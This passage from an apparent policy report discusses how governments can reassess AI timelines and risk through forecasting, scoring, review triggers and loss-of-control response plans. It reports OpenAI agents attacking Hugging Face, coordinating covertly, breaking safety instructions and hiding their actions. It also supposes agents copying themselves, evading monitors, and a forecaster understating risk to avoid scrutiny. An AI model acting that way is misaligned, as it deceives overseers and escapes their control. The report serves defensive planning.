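Three months later, they were surprised by how much AI was speeding up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, from August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given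 it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

An event with a probability below 4% is a good reason to revise a model. But METR was uncertain about its estimate and said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, much of the revision was unnecessary. The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A reviewer who grades them in 2028 will first have to determine whether companies or governments did so, because a deliberate slowdown could explain a missed date.

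### Why sceptics and worried experts don't converge

People with opposing views might agree more if they had time to examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked to one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

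At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a practically permanent collapse of civilisation. The median worried expert gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

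The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disbelief in advanced AI doesn't explain it either, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important cognitive fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it would remain hard to kill everyone. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

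The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. For a wider set of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts 40%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People whose estimates for this century differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore still support some of the same precautions.

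The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

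That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few years of monitoring will settle the argument. But these 22 people were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and officials with less fixed views might learn more from the same evidence. A reviewing body can also use the crux to decide what to test, since the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities rather than to more theory.

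### Updating on new findings

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a new finding should change a probability. The assessor first writes the probability as odds, so that 2% becomes 1 to 49, and then estimates how many times more likely the finding would be if the scenario were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an assessor gives a 2% chance that AI agents will escape human control and keep running for months. One study finds that agents copied themselves to a forbidden server, and another finds that agents hid their activity from a monitor. The assessor judges each result three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Then a year of audits at AI companies finds no agent evading control, which the assessor judges half as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false.

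| Evidence so far | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| First study | 1 × 3 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
| Second study | 3 × 3 | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| Audits | 9 × ½ | 4.5 to 49 | 8.4% |

If both studies relied on logs from the same faulty test, the second adds no evidence. The correct calculation is then 1 × 3 × ½, which gives odds of 1.5 to 49, or about 3%. By counting one source twice, the assessor has made the scenario look almost three times as likely as the evidence warrants.

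Real studies often overlap only partly, for instance because they run different tests on the same model. The assessor then has to estimate how much more likely the second result is under the scenario than otherwise, given the first result. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the final probability is 4.4%. Kokotajlo's three agreeing estimates also overlapped partly, because one person's assumptions influenced all of them.

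The arithmetic is simple, but people have to choose the ratios, and two reasonable assessors might choose 1.2 and 5 for the same study. Writing the ratios down at least shows where they disagree. A study's grade should also limit its ratio. A badly flawed experiment is nearly as likely to produce its result if the scenario is false as if it is true, so its ratio should be close to 1.

Bayes' rule also provides a check on forecasters who always move in the same direction. The institute gives the example of a worried expert who starts at 25% and identifies a crux with a 20% chance of being resolved positively. If it is, the expert's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it isn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%:

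0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be higher, on average, should raise this year's estimate. If a panel moves its predicted date for AGI earlier at every review, it has probably been responding too slowly to evidence it already had.

### Scoring forecasts, and the trouble with extinction

The most common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. A forecaster states a probability *p*, and afterwards the outcome *o* counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference:

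Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the mathematics Olympiad gets a score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A forecaster's record is the average of many such scores.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 50% to seem cautious would worsen the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% to seem decisive would worsen it to 0.30.

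One bad score proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% happen about one time in 43. An average score is also meaningless without a comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Reviewers therefore have to compare people's scores on the same questions.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare events, which matter most here. If a disaster happened after one forecaster gave it a 0.1% chance and another gave it 1%, they would score 0.998 and 0.980, although the second had thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 6.9 and 4.6. But with either score, it takes many events to distinguish good forecasters of rare disasters from lucky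 ones. In 100 independent cases, a 1% risk should occur about once and a 5% risk about five times, but there won't be 100 independent cases in which an intelligence explosion could occur.

Scoring works even less well for forecasts of extinction. In the institute's debate, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. If people are still alive in 2101, the sceptics will score almost exactly zero and the worried experts 0.04. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to calculate a score. Any score will therefore favour the lower estimate, so a forecaster who cared only about reputation would say 0%, whatever the real risk.

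A practical alternative is to score forecasts about earlier stages of the scenario, which can be checked. For example, forecasters could predict whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will have run for a month on machines that its developer can't shut down. They could also predict whether models will still deceive testers after being trained not to, or how quickly companies will regain control after an incident. Forecasters can also state in advance how each outcome would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. Reviewers can then check whether forecasters changed their estimates as promised, though not whether the new estimates are correct.

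A good record on these questions is still only limited evidence that someone's extinction forecasts are accurate. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

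### AI forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive, and AI may soon take over much of their work. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

The change came quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in another Metaculus comparison, professional forecasters led AI systems by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By May 2026 AI was approaching the combined forecast of all Metaculus users, though it still trailed the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten. Four months later AI systems won the Cup. The economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI would match top forecasters in one to two years now looks much better than the statistician Nate Silver's prediction of 10 to 15 years.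 Both are cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Live contests are more convincing than tests on past events, because the outcomes of past events may have leaked into the model's training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this risk as its reason for doubting several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

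With AI forecasters, reassessment could become nearly continuous. A ministry could ask several systems the same 500 questions every night and have its staff investigate any probability that moved sharply. It could also ask each question in 20 wordings to measure the framing effects that make surveys of researchers hard to interpret. Staff would need to compare forecasts made on the same date. Bright Line Watch, which surveys experts on American democracy, has published forecasts from three AI companies next to those of experts and the public. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) explains that the AI forecasts date from different days between mid-June and late July, so some of the differences may only reflect the news in between.

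Success in contests also shows skill only on questions that are answered within months. No AI system has a record on questions about the next 20 years, and the tournament's results suggest that short-term skill may not carry over to them. Daily forecasts could also become self-fulfilling, as scenarios can, a risk that Pérez-Ortiz (2024) raises in *From Prediction to Foresight*.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI forecaster built on a leading company's model does not meet this standard when the question is whether that company will lose control of its systems. Even without deliberate interference, ordinary training could make the model repeat its developer's view of the risks. Ten forecasters built on the same model may also share its mistakes, so their agreement could be no stronger evidence than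 a single forecast.

AI forecasts are harder to trust when the scenario is loss of control. If the worry is that AI systems deceive people about their intentions, a system asked for the probability might give a low number to avoid scrutiny. Nobody has shown that a forecasting system has done this, and a reviewing team can guard against it without giving up the speed of AI forecasting.

The team could use models from several developers and compare each model's accuracy on questions about AI with its accuracy on other subjects. It could also keep a copy of an old model that anyone can download and test it on each month's questions, since no developer could alter that copy. The human forecasters should record their estimates before they see the models'. If the models' estimates are consistently more reassuring than the humans' on AI, but not on elections or epidemics, the team should find out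 why before it lowers its estimate.

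## Setting review dates, triggers and prepared responses

A ministry can act on a new estimate only if the estimate arrives in time. It should therefore decide in advance when it will next review the scenarios, what would trigger an earlier review, and how it would respond to a worrying estimate.

### How often to look

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's finding that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) between team meetings held *t* months apart.

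| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | What a 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. An annual review during that period would have found that horizons had slightly more than tripled, which is about the increase a half-yearly review finds now.

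To know whether a review comes soon enough, the ministry also has to know how long it needs to act. Suppose a warning sign becomes visible *W* months before the harm. The ministry reviews the evidence every *I* months, and its protective measure has a lead time of *L* months. In the worst case, the sign appears the day after a review. The ministry finds it *I* months later, and the measure takes effect *L* months after that. To be in time even then, it needs:

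*I* + *L* < *W*

Suppose the sign is today's 27-hour horizon and the danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 2.6 doublings away, which gives the ministry about nine months of warning. If its measure takes six months, it has to hold reviews at least every three months. With half-yearly reviews, it would have only about an even chance of acting in time, depending on when the sign appeared.

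If the measure takes 18 months, even a ministry that checked every day would be about nine months late, so it has to act on an earlier sign. Quarterly reviews can add three months, which means it needs 21 months of warning. On this trend, the horizon at that point would be less than three hours, a level public models passed in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and by December METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A ministry that wants a measure this slow has to start it based on a forecast, while the indicator still looks harmless.

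Shortening lead time by a month helps as much as shortening the interval between reviews by a month. For example, a ministry that cuts its lead time from six months to three by drafting emergency legislation in advance gains as much as one that switches from half-yearly to quarterly reviews.

### What the sum leaves out

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes the results much later, and skips some models. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so published measurements may lag behind a danger that begins inside a company.

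People may then argue about what the measurements mean. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then, nearly four months had passed, which is longer than one doubling. In the example with nine months of warning and a six-month measure, an argument that long would make the ministry late however often it met.

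The warning time is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so nine months of warning could really be five or 13.

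The doubling time could also change. If AI sped up AI research enough to cut it to two months, the nine months would shrink to five. Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty was much more regular above 30 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone using the trend today.

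Frequent reviews can also lead people to react to noise. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours, close to the original median, though METR had changed its tasks and the figures may not be comparable. Looking again in March was sensible, but a ministry that had rewritten its plans then might have regretted it.

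### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND study for people who must make decisions before experts agree about AGI. They compared expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, examined how reliable each was, and declined to endorse a date. They favor using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, but they also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy. An official who is given only a 20% chance learns little about whether a decision would change it.

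They would time security measures according to what AI can do, and help for workers according to its effects on jobs. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Their two sample triggers for reassessment are AI completing multi-week software projects and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios with long timelines. Because annual assessments may be too slow, they recommend following several indicators in real time, more like the way financial firms follow markets.

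Yet the same study warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. It notes that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

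This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns but a weak one against automatic reviews, because a badly chosen trigger would waste only a few days' work on an unnecessary review. Governments may also have ignored the earlier milestones partly because nobody had agreed beforehand to act on them.

### How close are the triggers?

The shortest project that could reasonably count as "multi-week" is two weeks of full-time work, or 80 hours. Going from 27 hours to 80 takes about 1.6 doublings. On the current trend that would take under six months, so public models would reach 80 hours in May 2027. If the horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3, the date could be as early as January or as late as September.

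A model with an 80-hour horizon would still not quite meet RAND's condition, because it would fail half of the tasks of that length. METR also uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, mostly ones that software can score, and compares the models with people who are new to the work. Real projects depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the code, and METR has found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. But RAND's condition requires only that AI systems have demonstrated the capacity. One convincing success on a real three-week project might be enough, and a company could achieve that before the measured horizon reached 80 hours.

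The figures for AI research are harder to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through these points reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which the spread of a new technology often follows, reaches 50% around October 2026, which has already passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so an assessor should ask Anthropic for its figures since August.

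Claude worked under human supervision, so "led" doesn't mean the same as "substantially automated". Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and the figure covers only one company, whereas RAND's trigger concerns AI research in general. RAND doesn't specify whether the 50% refers to tasks, working hours or the value of the results, and the half that is easiest to automate may matter least. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. AI could therefore do well over half the tasks while people still made the decisions that determined how fast research progressed.

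The trigger might also come too late. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic think its progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If they are right, much of the acceleration RAND's trigger was meant to warn of may have arrived while Claude led only about a quarter of the work.

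The evidence for the doubling is mixed. METR's benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. Epoch AI found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A government that relies on such a trigger needs the right to see the underlying records.

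Despite these problems, the triggers matter in practice. AI may meet one or both by the middle of 2027, and a ministry that finished its annual assessment this month and planned the next for December 2027 would probably learn of it late.

### False alarms and missed warnings

If a team sets its trigger low, it will catch more real dangers and raise more false alarms. Suppose it examines 1,000 suspicious reports about AI agents, 20 of which concern a real danger. These invented numbers compare a sensitive trigger with a strict one:

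| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught, out of 20 | 19 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 196 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 38% |

The sensitive trigger catches seven more dangers but raises 176 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra danger caught. It is the better choice if missing a danger does more than 25 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That is easily true if each alarm means that two analysts spend an afternoon reading logs, but it might not be if each alarm means shutting down the country's data centres.

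Alarm fatigue can make the sensitive trigger catch fewer dangers than the strict one. Ten out of 11 of its alarms are false, so the people who answer them start to respond late or assume that the next one is false too, as hospital staff do when bedside monitors beep all day. Telling people to stay vigilant rarely helps, because responding this way is a reasonable use of limited time. If staff came to ignore half the alarms, the sensitive trigger would in practice catch only nine or ten of the 20 dangers.

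A ministry can use both triggers if it gives them different consequences. The sensitive one should set off something cheap that staff can do every time. Expensive actions should wait for stronger evidence, unless the danger is moving too fast. For example:

| Observation | Who acts | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator measures a time horizon above 80 hours | The assessment team | An early review within two weeks |
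| A second evaluator confirms it, and company records show that AI is speeding up research | The responsible minister | Outside inspectors go in, and the minister introduces legislation drafted in advance |
| An agent is running on machines that its developer can't shut down | An incident leader named beforehand | Cloud companies suspend the accounts at once, and the incident leader reviews the suspension within a day |

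The team should also record what it finds each time a trigger goes off. If a trigger has gone off 15 times and the team has found nothing, the record will help decide whether to change it, and staff will know that their complaints about it are taken seriously.

### Adaptive plans and general capabilities

Dutch flood planners have to decide what to build without knowing how fast the sea will rise. They use adaptive planning, choosing measures for the near future and working out in advance when they would have to switch to others. In the formal version that Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out in 2013, planners list the possible measures, such as higher dykes or a new storm barrier, and determine the conditions in which each would stop protecting people well enough. They then map which measures could follow each one and choose signposts to watch.

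Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen another 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the planners have 30 years before they must commit to the replacement. If the rise speeds up to two centimetres a year, they have five. Meanwhile they can reserve the land, which costs little and keeps the option open.

The method suits AI better than the timetable does. Dutch planners reassess their strategies every six years, long enough for a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months to grow about a millionfold. Predicting when a measure will fail is also harder with AI. Engineers can calculate the water level that a barrier will withstand, but nobody can calculate how capable AI agents must become before people can no longer monitor them. An AI security team would have to estimate that point from tests and leave a large margin.

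*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments build abilities that are useful in many crises rather than prepare for the few scenarios they consider most likely. The paper points out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which make up much of what this kind of planning is meant to address.

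Their August 2026 paper uses a library of 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios for variety, without assigning probabilities. For each one, they ask whether a government ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. These abilities include containing an already deployed model and organising action with other countries.

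Their pilot rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and the researchers supplied the ratings themselves. They "hold lightly" the resulting ranking. Still, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. A government could therefore start on those two abilities before settling how much risk it will accept. All but one of the 13 abilities needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, with no substitutes. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

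This approach copes better with surprises, because officials who know whom to call and what powers they have can use that knowledge in a crisis nobody imagined. It also reduces the argument over probabilities but doesn't end it, because whoever chooses what goes in the library decides which crises count most. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

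Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a government should have, but not when to invest in abilities it might need later. It also doesn't set triggers. Adaptive planning is better at timing, so a ministry could use their method to choose its basic preparations and adaptive planning to decide when to add the expensive ones. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators would work in an emergency.

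### Plans for losing control

Researchers at RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have published proposals for responding to a loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on them and divides the response by whether the loss of control is accidental, as might happen when many systems interact too fast for people to oversee, or adversarial, with an AI system deliberately working against the people trying to stop it.

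He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. He recommends planned escalation for an adversary, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. These steps fall into three classes of severity. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most severe, governments would cut off electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

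Even after officials contain the system, a hidden copy could start the incident again if they restore the network before removing the threat. Officials may also hesitate to cut the power if they expect hospitals and food supplies to fail, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to make both more resilient beforehand.

The division between accidents and adversaries may be hard to apply during an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unintended channel, which resembles Gruetzemacher's accidental kind, but they also broke into another company's systems, as an adversary would. METR published its account of the agents' motives only in August. Responders who don't yet know the cause can start with the circuit-breaker, because it does the least damage if they are wrong, and prepare to escalate while they investigate. The plan should limit how long they wait, because a capable adversary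 might use that time.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their own work in the second half of 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's September pause and a longer list of changes. Anthropic's delay became public on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

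| | What came before | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from August: some reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face in July | OpenAI | The company set a length of two weeks in advance |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | Work resumed after 11 days; frontier training now has no live internet access |
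| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Anthropic | The delay is still under way and will last at least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came closest to a trigger with a prepared response. It followed a specific event, and the company could look for a specific repair. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That makes the next pause faster, but someone still has to decide to order it.

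Anthropic acted on a judgement about its own readiness. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. The company then decided that it needed better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Advocates of precaution usually ask companies to act before an incident, as Anthropic did. But outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company has met a higher standard than whether an internet connection is closed, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met that standard.

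In November Anthropic delayed training by its own choice. Written rules would not necessarily have produced the delay. Mengesha and colleagues note that the current version of the company's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. The company could choose not to delay next time, when a competitor may be closer.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is much shorter than the delay, which lasts at least 42 days, because Anthropic's other research continues and much of what the company learns in the meantime will go into the model when training starts.

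Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead and barely change when the technology arrives. Two or three days is also a poor measure of the delay's success, since its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Lifland's group also favours a much longer pause and based its estimate on its own model of AI progress, so other forecasters should check it.

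*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The waiting period starts with each new model, so it doesn't depend on an incident happening first. Sixty days would be enough for several of METR's evaluations, but it took almost twice as long for the public to learn that there was a question about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

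## Bodies that already do this work

In each of the pauses of 2026, a company judged its own readiness. Several public bodies also assess advanced AI, and a minister who wants an outside opinion needs to know how much each can find out and whether anyone has to act on its findings. These bodies differ in their legal basis, how often they report and whether their remit includes radical scenarios. They also differ in whether they can test models before release, who has to respond to them and what they have published.

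### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England requested the *International AI Safety Report*. No treaty or law requires anyone to write or respond to it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition under Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. Supporting countries and organisations nominated an advisory panel, whose members gave technical feedback but could not veto findings.

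Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the wording later. By contrast, a minister can ignore the findings of Bengio and colleagues without contradicting anything the government has agreed to.

The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, however. Reviewers can correct mistakes about publicly known models, but the authors have no right to inspect models that a company uses only internally.

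The series depends heavily on Britain. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the copyright. The second edition also took its scenarios from the OECD and some of its forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Reusing this material saves work, but an error in either source can now reach every government that relies on the report.

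### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly set out its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Each year they present a report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. They can also publish shorter briefs when they think it necessary.

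The UN General Assembly adopted these rules without a vote in August 2025, but it approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer reported that an American official, Lovelace, complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the panel's members are American.

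The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In the report, the panel (2026) wrote that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It listed self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" among the long-term possibilities but gave no dates, so a later panel will struggle to say whether this forecast was right.

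The panel was much more precise about the economy, citing conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. At the other extreme, it described a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. In a survey, economists, AI researchers and forecasters gave a median estimate of about 1.2% a year for AI's contribution by 2030, or about 2% if AI advanced rapidly. They disagreed mostly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

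Some of the report was soon out of date. The panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but by November METR estimated 3.6 months.

The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research, so the panel has no models of its own to test. The panel acknowledged that this matters, writing that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent assessment "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". For many countries the panel may still be the best source available, since most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

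### A brief on loss of control

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It came out about two months after the attack, far sooner than an annual report would have. No preset trigger required the panel to write it, so how soon the next one appears will depend on the members' judgement.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Bengio said that motive, capability and opportunity, the three conditions for loss of control, had come together in a real system. The panel called neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. If so, better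 isolation would have stopped this attack without removing its cause.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This is broader than a definition requiring that control be very hard or impossible to regain. An agent that staff can stop nine times out of ten would arguably meet the panel's definition, though staff could usually recover from its actions. Comparing the panel's conclusions with another body's therefore requires checking which definition each one used.

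The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it makes no recommendations because the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Instead, the panel reviewed how people manage dangers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

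Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They think it neglected corporate liability, which courts and regulators already know how to use. The panel did mention the neglected cybersecurity, so the criticism is a little too strong. But a government that reads about misaligned goals may well fund research when it could also enforce existing law.

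Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel as opaque. Its rules support this criticism on one point, because candidates must disclose conflicts of interest but the UN doesn't have to publish the disclosures. The UN does have to publish donations, and the preliminary report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He warns that institutions that fail to balance these needs lose authority and wither. The American vote against the panel's members suggests that the panel already lacks some political support, whatever the quality of its science.

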